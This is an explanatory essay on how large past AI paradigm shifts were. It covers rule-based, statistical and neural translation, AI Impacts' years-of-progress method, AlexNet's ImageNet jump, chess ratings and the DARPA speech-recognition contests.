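# How large past paradigm shifts in AI were, measured after the fact

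## The transitions from symbolic to statistical to deep learning

Since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave the field its name, AI researchers have replaced most of their working methods at least twice. Until about the late 1980s, they mainly used symbolic AI, in which people wrote down rules, logic and knowledge for a program to apply. From about the 1990s to the early 2010s, most of them used statistical learning, in which a program estimates the numbers in a fairly simple model from data. People usually choose the features the model works on, meaning measurable properties of the input such as the ending of a word. Since the 2010s, the dominant method has been deep learning, which uses networks made of many layers of simple arithmetic units. Training adjusts the connections between the units to improve the output, and in the process the network forms its own features from the data.

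### One task, three methods

Translation shows the difference well, because researchers have tried all three approaches on it and described in detail what they did.

In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed journalists in New York a program that translated Russian sentences into English. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) reconstructs how it worked. The dictionary held 250 stems and endings, each with one or two English equivalents and a set of number codes, and six rules operated on the codes. For example, the stem "ugl-" means either coal or angle depending on its ending. Its entry listed "coal" first and "angle" second, and carried the code 121. That code triggered a rule that checked the next entry and printed the first equivalent if the code there was 221, or the second if it was 222. In the word "ugla" the ending "-a" carried 222,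 so the machine printed "angle". Another rule swapped the words of "gyeneral mayor" to give "major general". Linguists had coded all of the program's Russian by hand. Newspapers quoted Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, as forecasting working translation in important fields within three to five years.

IBM came back to the problem decades later with no grammar at all. Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, started from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which the law requires in both English and French, and extracted about three million pairs of matching sentences. Given a French sentence T, their program searched for the English sentence S with the highest probability Pr(S | T). By Bayes' theorem,

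Pr(S | T) = Pr(S) × Pr(T | S) / Pr(T),

and since Pr(T) is the same for every candidate, the program only had to maximise the product on top. Pr(S) measures how plausible S is as English, judged by how often one word follows another. Pr(T | S) measures how likely S is to give rise to the French sentence. It combines the chance that an English word yields a particular French word, the chance that it yields none, one or several, and the chance that the result lands in a given position.

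The team began by assuming that every French word was an equally likely translation of every English word, then repeatedly re-estimated the probabilities from the sentence pairs. The program eventually gave "le" a probability of 0.610 as a translation of "the", and "la" 0.178. It gave "bravo" a probability of 0.992 as a translation of "hear", because English-speaking members shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking ones shout "Bravo!". People chose the form of the model and gathered the text, from which the program estimated the 17 million numbers in the version used for translation. On 73 new sentences with a small vocabulary, 48% of the results were reasonable translations.

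Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, translated English into French without specifying a separate word table or model of word order. They used two long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), neural networks that process a sequence one word at a time and carry a running state forward. The first turned an English sentence into 8,000 numbers, and the second turned those numbers into French. Together they had 384 million adjustable parameters and were trained on 12 million sentence pairs. The researchers' design choices still mattered. Feeding in the source sentence backwards raised the score from 25.9 to 30.6 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording overlaps with a human translator's. Five such networks together scored 34.8, compared with 33.3 for a standard statistical system and 37.0 for the best system of the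 day on the same test.

In 1954 people wrote the knowledge itself, in 1990 they wrote the form of the model, and in 2014 they wrote little beyond the network's design and training procedure. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023) describes the same progression across AI as the removal of successive bottlenecks. Extracting rules from experts could take years, and the resulting systems were brittle. Learning from data removed the need to extract rules, but people still had to turn each medical scan or doctor's note into features until deep networks could take in the raw data. Deep networks are less transparent than the earlier systems. Anyone can trace "angle" back to the code 222, and Brown's team could look up "bravo" in a table, but the 8,000 numbers in the 2014 network are unlabeled.

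### An outline chronology

The dates of these transitions are rough and vary between historians. For translation, *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020) says that rule-based methods dominated until the end of the 1980s and that statistical methods were still dominant in 2015. *Neural Machine Translation* (2020), a survey, says rule-based methods dominated until the 2000s. The sources probably disagree partly because research changed before products did. Church and Liberman recall in *The Future of Computational Linguistics* (2021) that the main computational linguistics conference had very few statistical papers in 1990 and very few non-statistical ones a decade later. Expert systems, the rule-based programs that companies bought to capture specialists' knowledge, had peaked in the 1980s. The usual landmark for deep learning is 2012,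 when the neural network AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest, as IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* recounts. Translation moved to deep learning around 2016.

Two later shifts happened inside deep learning. In 2017 the LSTM was the established design for text. It had to finish one word before starting the next, so extra processors did little to speed up training on a single sentence. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which doesn't carry a state from one word to the next. For each word, a transformer layer computes a weight for every word in the sentence and takes a weighted sum of their representations. It does this for all words at once. After three and a half days of training on eight GPUs, the paper's larger model beat the best earlier English-to-German translation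 result by more than 2 BLEU points. Transformers then replaced LSTMs in most work on language.

The other shift changed how language models were trained. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a language model it had trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to write out a chain of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems on a 2024 qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, compared with 12% for its earlier GPT-4o. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek openly described a similar method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The method adds rounds of further training to an existing language model. People call models trained this way reasoning models.

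These approaches became dominant in a different order from the one in which they were proposed. The mathematician Warren Weaver proposed a statistical approach to translation in 1949, five years before the Georgetown demonstration. Researchers soon abandoned it on theoretical grounds, though Brown and colleagues thought the real obstacles were weak computers and a lack of machine-readable text. Neural networks also predate the statistical period. Frank Rosenblatt published the perceptron, a simple trainable network, in 1958. Church and Liberman date a second wave of enthusiasm to 1986, which faded in the 1990s as statistical learning grew, and a third to 2006. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), another survey, describes years in which neural networks were components of statistical translation systems, before they became the main approach.

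The measured speed of a transition depends on the starting date. Neural networks took more than half a century to take over translation if we count from the perceptron, but about two years if we count from 2014, when a neural network first beat a standard statistical system on a large test. Both figures are correct, but the second better measures how fast a field moves once it has a reason to change.

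### What Kuhn meant by a paradigm

The phrase "paradigm shift" comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn used "paradigm" in more than one sense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains. In the narrow sense, a paradigm is an exemplar, a piece of work so successful that others model their own on it, as astronomers did with Ptolemy's computations of the planets. In the broad sense, it is everything a scientific community shares, including theories, instruments, values and metaphysics. Most of the time scientists do "normal science", solving puzzles within the paradigm. As troublesome results accumulate, scientists lose confidence in the paradigm, and in the resulting crisis a rival may replace it.

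Kuhn argued that a revolution differs in kind from normal science, not just in its rate of progress. The new paradigm loses some of the old one's explanations. Each paradigm also has its own standards for a good solution, so the two sides may have no common measure for comparing their theories. Kuhn called this incommensurability.

Dhar applies the scheme to AI fairly directly, with if-then rules, labelled data and the multi-layer network as successive exemplars. It fits in places, since the loss of transparency looks a lot like the loss of explanations that Kuhn described. But Kuhn was writing about the natural sciences, according to a Routledge article on him, and much of AI is engineering, where researchers adopt methods because they work. Rival approaches also overlap for decades. Church and Liberman warn against a winner-take-all picture of their own field, where research communities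 have shrunk almost to nothing and then grown back. In AI, then, "paradigm shift" usually means only that most researchers in a field give up one kind of method for another, with or without a crisis or a change of world view.

The shift from statistical methods to deep learning departs most from Kuhn's account in having a common measure. The 2014 network and its statistical rival translated the same test sentences and were scored with the same formula, so the change can be measured. The earlier shift from symbolic to statistical methods is harder to measure. Georgetown's linguists chose sentences in 1954 to suit their six rules, whereas IBM's team in 1990 used sentences that were new to its program, and no common score links the two. Dhar notes that expert systems were difficult to evaluate. Kuhn's worry about common measures therefore partly applies to the earlier shift, and the evidence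 for that shift is thinner.

### Three meanings of "large"

The size of a paradigm shift can be measured in three ways. A discontinuity is a result well above the earlier trend when the new method arrives, and its size is the number of years of progress, at the old rate, that it delivered at once. A change of rate is a lasting difference in the pace of progress afterwards. Time to majority measures how quickly people adopt a method, as the number of years from its first clear success to its use in most of a field's papers, contest entries or products.

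A hypothetical example shows how they differ. Suppose the best score on a test rises by 2 points a year and reaches 58 in year 5. Someone then introduces a new method in year 6.

| Year | Old trend, continued | Best score | Papers using the new method | Best score in a variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58 | 58 | 0% | 58 |
| 6 | 60 | 70 | 2% | 60 |
| 7 | 62 | 72 | 5% | 64 |
| 8 | 64 | 74 | 10% | 68 |
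| 9 | 66 | 76 | 18% | 72 |
| 10 | 68 | 78 | 28% | 76 |
| 11 | 70 | 80 | 40% | 80 |
| 12 | 72 | 82 | 52% | 84 |

The score of 70 in year 6 is 10 points above trend. The old method, improving by 2 points a year, would have reached 70 in year 11, so the discontinuity is five years. The score then keeps rising by 2 points a year, so the rate of progress does not change. Adoption is slow, and most papers don't use the new method until year 12, six years after its first success. The size of the shift therefore depends on whether it is measured by the jump in score, the change in rate, or the speed of adoption.

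In the variant, the new method starts on the old trend and then gains 4 points a year, so there is no discontinuity. It catches up by year 11 and then pulls ahead. A comparison of the two methods in year 6 would therefore have favored the one that does worse in the long run.

Different measures of a real shift can also disagree. The 2014 translation network scored below the best system of its day, yet the field switched to neural translation within a few years. Heavy computing demands can slow adoption even while scores improve, and *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) explained that they had hindered the practical use of neural translation. The measured size of a shift depends on the test as well. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* shows that reasoning models gained a great deal on competition mathematics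 and very little on guessing where a photograph was taken.

### Why forecasters ask

Some people expect advanced AI, meaning systems that match or surpass people at most intellectual work, to arrive abruptly through a new method. Others expect it to come from a continuation of trends already visible. These views imply very different amounts of warning, and past changes of method are among the few pieces of evidence for choosing between them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave one reason to take new methods seriously in a January 2025 essay, which Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* quotes. He wrote that reasoning training was a paradigm still "early on the scaling curve", where modest extra spending brings big gains. The historical record can show whether earlier shifts in AI behaved like that, but it contains only two main transitions and a handful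 of smaller ones in about seventy years.

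## Measuring a jump against the earlier trend, with ImageNet as the example

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, spent several years looking for sudden jumps in the history of technology, hoping to learn how likely such a jump is in AI. It measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled. It applied this measure to pyramids, steamships and explosives, and to two AI records, chess ratings and results in the ImageNet contest, which AlexNet won in 2012.

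### The years-of-progress method

The procedure, which AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out, begins with a measure, such as the pounds of cotton a worker can gin in a day, and a list of the records at each date. For every new record, the researcher decides what the trend had been until then and works out its average yearly rate. Let x₀ be the previous record, x₁ the new one, r the earlier yearly rate and t the years between the two records. The size of the discontinuity is then

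D = (x₁ − x₀) / r − t.

Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least 10 years and large if it is at least 100. Because elapsed time is subtracted, a measure that stays flat for a century and then catches up to its old trend overnight has a discontinuity of zero.

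Estimating r, the rate of the earlier trend, takes the most judgement. AI Impacts treats a trend as linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, and for an exponential trend it applies the same formula to logarithms. It calculates the rate from the first and last points of the chosen stretch rather than fitting a line through all the points. After a single jump it keeps the old rate, and it starts a new trend only after two fast steps in a row.

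The choice of curve for the earlier trend can enormously change how large a jump appears. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was around 400 years ahead of exponential growth in the size of British warships. But Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that steepens faster than an exponential. The Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

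The last step is to judge whether the discontinuity is "robust", meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point falls well outside any plausible continuation of it. Discontinuities in short or noisy series rarely meet this standard.

The method describes what happened, not what people at the time could have foreseen. Korzekwa (2020) separates these questions in *Description vs simulated prediction*, arguing that it is hard to say what anyone would have predicted about weapons just before the nuclear bomb, and that such reconstructions are hard to compare across technologies. A large discontinuity need not have been a surprise. The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, raised the speed at which a weapon could cross the Atlantic by about 500 years' worth of progress. But rockets had been improving faster than planes for some time, and an unpowered missile has to fly at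 thousands of miles an hour to cross an ocean. Grace thinks someone watching both trends could plausibly have predicted the jump.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology.

| | 10 years or more | 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 |
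| Robust discontinuities | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 |
| Trends with at least one robust one | 16 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 discontinuities that were both large and robust, since one event can affect several trends. The events were the Pyramid of Djoser, the Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile, and a superconductor discovered in 1987. The nuclear bomb was the most extreme departure from a steady trend. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to twice the power of TNT, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT, a discontinuity of roughly 7,000 years.

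Averaged across the trends, a large robust discontinuity occurred in about 0.1% of years. At that rate, a trend has roughly a one in ten chance of such an event in a century. (Pooling the years of all the trends gives about 0.02%, but thousands of those years are ancient ones with poor data.) These events accounted for 14% of the total progress in an average trend. So 0.1% is a starting estimate for the chance of a jump next year, and 14% is a starting estimate for the chance that a particular advance, whenever it comes, will arrive as part of a jump.

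Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a relatively sharp change in rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. It then jumped by 140 years' worth of progress in 1987, and AI Impacts put the new rate at 5.7 degrees a year. If the link is real, a jump suggests that more fast progress will follow. Grace called this a quick observation that someone should check before relying on it. Part of the link may also arise because records arrive at intervals. If the rate rises between two records, the next one lies above the old trend and looks like a jump.

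The trends aren't a random sample, because AI Impacts collected about 90 suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, then pursued those that looked promising and had usable data. It therefore treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list not compiled with jumps in mind. He read up on each one and judged by eye, finding a discontinuity in 19 and a possible one in another 13. He rated 12 of the 50 (24%) as "big". Guessing that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' tests, he estimated that about 4 in 50 technologies have a large, robust discontinuity at some point.

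Someone from AI Impacts replied that the group had already studied seven of the technologies Sempere thought had plausibly had big discontinuities, and had confirmed large, robust ones in three, close to his guess of a third. His 24% is lower than the 32% of AI Impacts' trends that had a large robust discontinuity, and his 4 in 50 is much lower, as we would expect from a list that wasn't selected for discontinuities. Still, 24% is high for an ordinary list of technologies, which suggests that big jumps turn up even when people don't go looking for them. But that figure rests on one person's reading of encyclopedia articles, and Sempere suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many.

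In AI Impacts' data, discontinuities were more common in trends that measure a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 discontinuities each. The other 22, which include technical measures and measures closer to the purpose of the whole effort, such as how well a treatment works, averaged 0.7. One possible reason is that a feature can increase sharply just because somebody decides to pay for it. The Great Eastern, for example, was a commercial failure, and nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

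### Four decades of chess

Neither of the two AI records contains a jump worth ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate, and the chess record is very smooth. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against each other on standard hardware and publishes their Elo ratings, in which the gap between two players predicts the score between them. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats the best rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018 as following a straight line. The most notable jump above that line, in 2008, was worth four years of progress. That year the association moved some programs to a much faster computer just as a strong new program, Rybka 3, took the lead. Rating lists that kept their old hardware also jumped, but by less, so both changes probably contributed.

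*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives the top chess program of 1984 a rating of 1,631. Adrien (2024) gives 3,586 for the leader in November 2024, an average gain of 49 points a year over forty years. Programming methods changed during that time, and by 2024 Leela Chess Zero, which relies on a deep neural network, was level with Stockfish, a program with a very different design. Yet the top rating was still on the earlier trend. A field can therefore adopt a new kind of method without a visible jump in its main measure, or even a change in how fast that measure improves.

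The list also leaves out the most famous event in computer chess, Deep Blue's 1997 win over the world champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue was an IBM machine that ran on special hardware. Its win drew enormous attention as the point where machines overtook people, but steady progress can cross human level without any jump in the trend.

### AlexNet's jump on three scales

In the ImageNet contest, programs had to name the object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. Each program had five guesses per photograph, and its error was the share of test photographs for which all five were wrong. Until 2012 the winners used statistical learning on features that people had designed. A typical entry described many small patches of a photograph by their shapes and colours, condensed the descriptions into one long list of numbers, and passed it to a simple classifier. AlexNet, which a University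 of Toronto team entered under the name SuperVision, worked from the raw pixels and learned its own features during about a week of training on two graphics processors.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) lists the winning error rates up to 2014. Microsoft's residual network won in 2015 with an error rate of 3.57%.

| Year | Winner | Features | Error | Fall from the year before |
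|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | Designed by people | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | Xerox | Designed by people | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | Learned | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Learned | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | Learned | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | Residual network | Learned | 3.57% | 47% |

Many accounts give AlexNet's error as 15.3%. The official ImageNet results list two entries from the Toronto team, one trained only on the photographs the contest supplied (16.4%) and one that also used extra photographs from the wider ImageNet collection (15.3%). The other winning errors that Russakovsky and colleagues compare come from supplied data alone, so 16.4% is the fair figure to compare with them.

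AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures the jump in three ways. On the raw error, the best score had improved by 2.4 percentage points in a year, and AlexNet improved it by another 9.4 points in the next year:

(25.8 − 16.4) / (28.2 − 25.8) − 1 = 9.4 / 2.4 − 1 ≈ 2.9 years.

The raw error is a poor scale for a trend, however. Going from 50% wrong to 49% is probably much easier than going from 2% to 1%, so a straight line in percentage points isn't what we should expect. The logarithm of the error treats equal proportional cuts as equal progress:

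ln(25.8 / 16.4) / ln(28.2 / 25.8) − 1 = 0.453 / 0.089 − 1 ≈ 4.1 years.

The reciprocal of the error is the number of photographs a program gets through per mistake. It rose from 3.5 to 3.9 and then to 6.1:

(1/0.164 − 1/0.258) / (1/0.258 − 1/0.282) − 1 = 2.22 / 0.33 − 1 ≈ 5.7 years.

AI Impacts rounds these to 3, 4 and 6 years and considers the last two scales more plausible. With the 15.3% entry, the figures would be 3.4, 4.9 and 7.1 years. All of these figures fall short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity, even though AlexNet is one of the most famous results in modern AI.

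### A trend with two points

All three results come from dividing by the same small number, the gain between 2010 and 2011. The contest had only two earlier years of results when AlexNet entered, the minimum AI Impacts requires to calculate a discontinuity. If the 2010 winner had scored 27.0%, the gain to 2011 would have been 1.2 points, half the actual figure. The next table shows the result for this starting point and two others.

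| Best error in 2010 | Gain to 2011 | Jump, raw error | Jump, logarithm | Jump, reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27.0% (half the gain) | 1.2 points | 6.8 years | 9.0 years | 11.9 years |
| 28.2% (actual) | 2.4 points | 2.9 years | 4.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 30.6% (twice the gain) | 4.8 points | 1.0 years | 1.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 33.6% (the runner-up) | 7.8 points | 0.2 years | 0.7 years | 1.5 years |

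A difference of 1.2 points in a score from 2010 would more than double the jump and make AlexNet a substantial discontinuity on the reciprocal scale. The last row uses an actual 2010 score. Xerox came second that year with an error rate of 33.6% and won in 2011 with 25.8%. If the NEC team had not entered in 2010, the contest would have shown a gain of 7.8 points in its first year, and AlexNet would have been almost on trend.

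The main problem is that the earlier trend depends on which teams entered. Eleven teams took part in 2010 and just four in 2011, and in both years the winner was more than 5 points ahead of the runner-up. Chance in the choice of test photographs is a smaller problem. Russakovsky and colleagues calculated a 99.9% confidence interval of only 16.0% to 16.8% for AlexNet's score.

The test also changed. The organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012. Russakovsky and colleagues still consider the years comparable, because the number of categories and the amount of training data stayed about the same. One detail in the official results suggests the 2012 test may have been harder. Xerox, now working with the French institute INRIA, reported that better training had improved its method by about 2% on practice data, yet its contest error rose from 25.8% in 2011 to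 27.1% in 2012. If the 2012 test was harder, AlexNet's real gain was larger than 9.4 points.

We can also compare AlexNet with its rivals in the same contest, so that the gap between them is measured on a single test. The best 2012 entry with hand-designed features had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the winner a year earlier. The older methods had gained 2.0 points since 2010, or 1.0 a year. AlexNet was 9.8 points ahead of them, which is almost ten years of progress at that pace, or nearly thirteen on the logarithmic scale. This comparison depends on the older methods having stalled, which nobody knew before the 2012 contest. It measures the new method's lead over the old ones, whereas AI Impacts compares the new record with the trend in earlier records.

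AlexNet was between almost zero and about a dozen years ahead of the earlier trend, with central estimates of 3 to 6 years. The earlier trend has only two data points, too few to narrow the range further.

### The change of rate after 2012

The years after AlexNet give firmer evidence, since there are more of them and the classification test stayed the same from 2012 to 2014. On the logarithmic scale the yearly gain was 0.089 before AlexNet. From 2012 to 2015 it averaged

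ln(16.4 / 3.57) / 3 = 1.525 / 3 ≈ 0.508,

which means that the error fell by about 40% a year where it had previously fallen by 9%. Progress was nearly six times as fast. The gain in the year of AlexNet itself, 0.453, was slightly below this new average, and the gains of 2014 and 2015 were both larger. Seen from 2015, AlexNet's result looks like the first year of a faster trend.

We can compare the jump with the change of rate by working out how far each had moved the record ahead of the old trend by 2015.

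| | Raw error | Logarithm | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain, 2010–2011 | 2.4 points | 0.089 | 0.33 |
| Yearly gain, 2012–2015 | 4.3 points | 0.508 | 7.3 |
| Lead from the 2012 jump | 2.9 years | 4.1 years | 5.7 years |
| Further lead gained by 2015 | 2.3 years | 14.1 years | 63 years |

On the logarithmic scale, the faster rate contributed more than three times as much as the jump within three years. This conclusion is more robust than the estimate of the jump's size. Even if we start from the runner-up's 33.6% in 2010, the rate still almost doubles after 2012, and the change of rate adds 2.8 years, compared with 0.7 from the jump. The conclusion does depend on the scale, since the jump contributes slightly more when measured on the raw error. However, the raw error had little room left to fall, and at 4.3 points a year it would have reached zero before the end of 2016.

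Some of the faster progress came from more people trying more ideas, on hardware that improved each year, rather than from the method itself. Russakovsky and colleagues count 21 teams from 2010 to 2012 combined, 24 in 2013 and 36 in 2014. AlexNet's success presumably attracted many of the new entrants, so its effect on the rate of progress includes their work as well as the merits of deep networks.

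The pattern was different in the contest's second task, which also required programs to draw a box around the object they named. The best error fell from 42.5% in 2011 to 34.2% in 2012, 30.0% in 2013 and 25.3% in 2014. Those are falls of 20%, 12% and 16%, so progress was fastest in 2012, the year of AlexNet. There is no earlier trend to compare them with, since the organisers introduced the task in 2011 and only two teams tried it that year. AlexNet was less of a breakthrough at locating objects than at naming them, and the Toronto team won the locating task despite what Russakovsky and colleagues consider a weaker detection model.

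### Contest entries by method

The teams changed methods even faster than the scores improved. In 2012, the official results list 16 entries from six teams in the classification task. Only two entries, both from the Toronto team, used a deep network. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the "vast majority" of entries used one in 2013 and "almost all teams" did in 2014, but they don't give exact counts for those years. *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?*, an Entropic Thoughts blog post that plots contest results by method, describes the same switch from one or two attempts to almost everyone within a year.

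From 2010 to 2012, no team without a deep network had an error below 25.8%. In 2013, 13 of the 18 teams in the classification task were below 22%, which is hard to explain unless most had changed methods. Nine of the 18 beat AlexNet's 16.4% within a year of its appearance. By this rough check, the time to majority in this contest was one year.

Some of the teams had switched to deep networks. Oxford's group had an error rate of 27.0% in 2012 with hand-designed features, and 7.3% in 2014 with networks of up to 19 layers. Other teams were new, and a contest can change quickly just because different people enter it. The switch was less complete outside classification. In 2013 the organisers added object detection, where a program has to find every object in a photograph that belongs to any of 200 categories. The University of Amsterdam won with a system built mainly on hand-designed colour features,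 and used a deep network only to adjust the scores at the end.

A new method probably reaches majority use faster in contests than in any other setting. Everyone sees the ranking on the same day, the next deadline is a year away, and a team that keeps the losing method can expect to lose again. Ordinary research groups and companies have weaker reasons to switch quickly.

### Saturation and the choice of measure

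ImageNet became less useful as a measure as scores approached the limit. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) cites an error of 5.1% for a person who had practised on the categories. In 2015 a single residual network had an error of about 4.5%, and the winning entry combined several networks to reach 3.57%. Progress continued to 2020 but more slowly. The slowdown is weak evidence that deep learning was running out of ideas, because a benchmark can't record a gain larger than the error that remains. After 2014, a second advance of 9.4 points was impossible.

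Labeling mistakes lower the ceiling further. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the test photographs had labels so wrong or ambiguous that even a perfect program would miss them. We would then subtract 2 percentage points from every error rate before taking logarithms. AlexNet's jump would be 4.2 years, almost unchanged. But the average yearly gain after 2012 would rise from 0.51 to 0.74, because 2 points is a small part of the 16.4% error at the start of that period and more than half of the 3.57% error at the end. Labeling mistakes therefore distort estimates of the later rate much more than estimates of a jump early in a benchmark's life.

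The other distortion comes from choosing the measure after the event. People study ImageNet because AlexNet won it, just as AI Impacts looked at bridges and ships because somebody had suggested that their progress had jumped. Once we know the outcome, we can also choose among many reasonable measures. The classification scores show a modest jump followed by faster progress, while the localization scores show a fast year followed by slower ones. Comparing machines with people can make the change look even more dramatic. Five untrained people who tried the classification task for AI Impacts had a median error of 19%. By that standard, machines took more than 14 years to reach a beginner's level, then three to pass a trained person.

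Hindsight can just as easily make a jump look gradual. A commenter on Sempere's post objected that researchers can make almost any development look continuous if they search enough archives and have enough variables to choose from. A change that a few specialists watched build up for years may still surprise people outside the field. Sempere answered that he had counted fast but gradual developments, such as wartime radar, as discontinuities. That answers the objection for his own list, but AI Impacts' stricter definition excludes such cases whenever progress was already fast beforehand. The ImageNet result, a discontinuity of 4 years, may therefore still have surprised researchers who had never followed the contest, or who had followed it and expected the next winner to score about 24%.

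## Speech recognition and machine translation before and after each transition

The ImageNet contest began in 2010, so it covers only the shift to deep learning. Speech recognition and machine translation went through both that shift and the earlier one to statistical methods, so the two can be compared. The earlier shift is harder to measure because these fields adopted shared tests at about the same time as statistical methods. Before then, most researchers tested their programs on material they had chosen themselves, so few of their scores are comparable with later ones.

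### How funders' tests changed what counted as progress

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace the shared tests to a funding crisis. They interviewed 45 people, including officials who had introduced the tests. Until the mid-1980s DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, gave large grants to a few leading AI researchers and asked for little in return. Its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work. According to one history of the period, the managers watched for nervousness and sweat when researchers presented to each other. Speech recognition had a particularly bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline.

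In 1985 the DARPA manager Allen Sears, who had only a small budget for speech, proposed a contest. Teams would build programs to transcribe recordings they had not heard, the most accurate program would win the grant, and everyone would have to share their methods. Charles Wayne, another DARPA manager, ran the first contest in 1987 with two entries: a rule-based program from Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon University and a statistical one from the company BBN. The statistical program won narrowly, which surprised everyone involved. Five more teams joined in 1988, and the statistical program won decisively. Koch and Peterson don't give the scores.

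A symbolic AI project could once win support with a theory of how people think, illustrated on a small puzzle, but in the contests only accuracy on new data mattered. Koch and Peterson argue that this settled disputes that years of debate had not, but that it also had a drawback. Early machine-learning papers often plotted accuracy against the amount of training data, so a method could stand out by learning from few examples. Later papers mostly printed a table of final scores, and the main conferences came close to requiring a record score for publication.

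The contests make the first transition hard to measure. They may have sped up progress on their own by giving teams a common goal and spreading successful methods, so we can't credit statistics with all of the progress after 1987. They may also have suited statistical programs. DARPA chose tasks it could score by counting, and a count of words treats every word alike, so a rule-based program that got the important words right could still lose.

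### Speech recognition from rules to statistics

The usual score in speech recognition is the word error rate. It compares the program's transcript with a correct one and counts the words that the program replaced (S), left out (D) or added (I). If the correct transcript has N words,

WER = (S + D + I) / N.

If someone says "show all ships in the strait" and the program prints "show ships in a strait now", it has left out "all", replaced "the" with "a" and added "now". That makes three errors for six spoken words, an error rate of 50%. The rate can exceed 100% if a program adds many words.

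DARPA funded a large speech program from 1971 to 1976, and some error rates survive from that time. Hearsay-I, an early Carnegie Mellon system, got 45% of words wrong on average over a wide range of tasks, but 7% wrong on spoken chess moves, for which its builders had trained it carefully. An error rate is therefore of little use unless the task is also known. A later Carnegie Mellon system, Harpy, met the program's target of misunderstanding fewer than 10% of sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary.

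Frederick Jelinek, who led IBM's speech group at the time, was unimpressed by the project. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), he recalls that DARPA declared it a success because it "met its goals". He thought the best system was Dragon, built by James and Janet Baker, two graduate students at Carnegie Mellon. Dragon used hidden Markov models, while most of the other teams relied on stored sound patterns and hand-written rules. Jelinek was hardly neutral, since his own group used the same approach as Dragon and later hired both Bakers.

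A hidden Markov model represents a word as a chain of states, each standing roughly for part of a sound. The speaker is in one state at a time. Each state has probabilities for the measurable sounds it can produce and for whether the speaker stays in it or moves to the next. The states are called "hidden" because nobody can observe them directly, but a program can estimate all the probabilities from recordings. It can then search for the most probable words with the formula that Brown and colleagues at IBM later used for translation, with the recorded sound in place of the French sentence.

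IBM began in 1972 with an artificial grammar that produced sentences such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol." Jelinek and his colleagues introduced perplexity to compare the difficulty of such tasks. It is roughly the number of equally likely words a program has to choose between at each point. Jelinek puts it at about 7 for IBM's grammar and about 2 for DARPA's, so equal error rates on the two would have meant different levels of skill.

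Around 1978 the group began working on real business correspondence with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. A linguist had offered to write a small grammar for it but never did, so the group predicted each word from the two before it. By 1984 the system, Tangora, ran almost as fast as people spoke. It still needed separate training for each speaker, who had to pause after every word. Jelinek gives no error rates for Tangora, and DARPA's teams never tried its task, so there is no measurement of how much better statistical methods were than other methods between the 1970s program and the 1987 contest.

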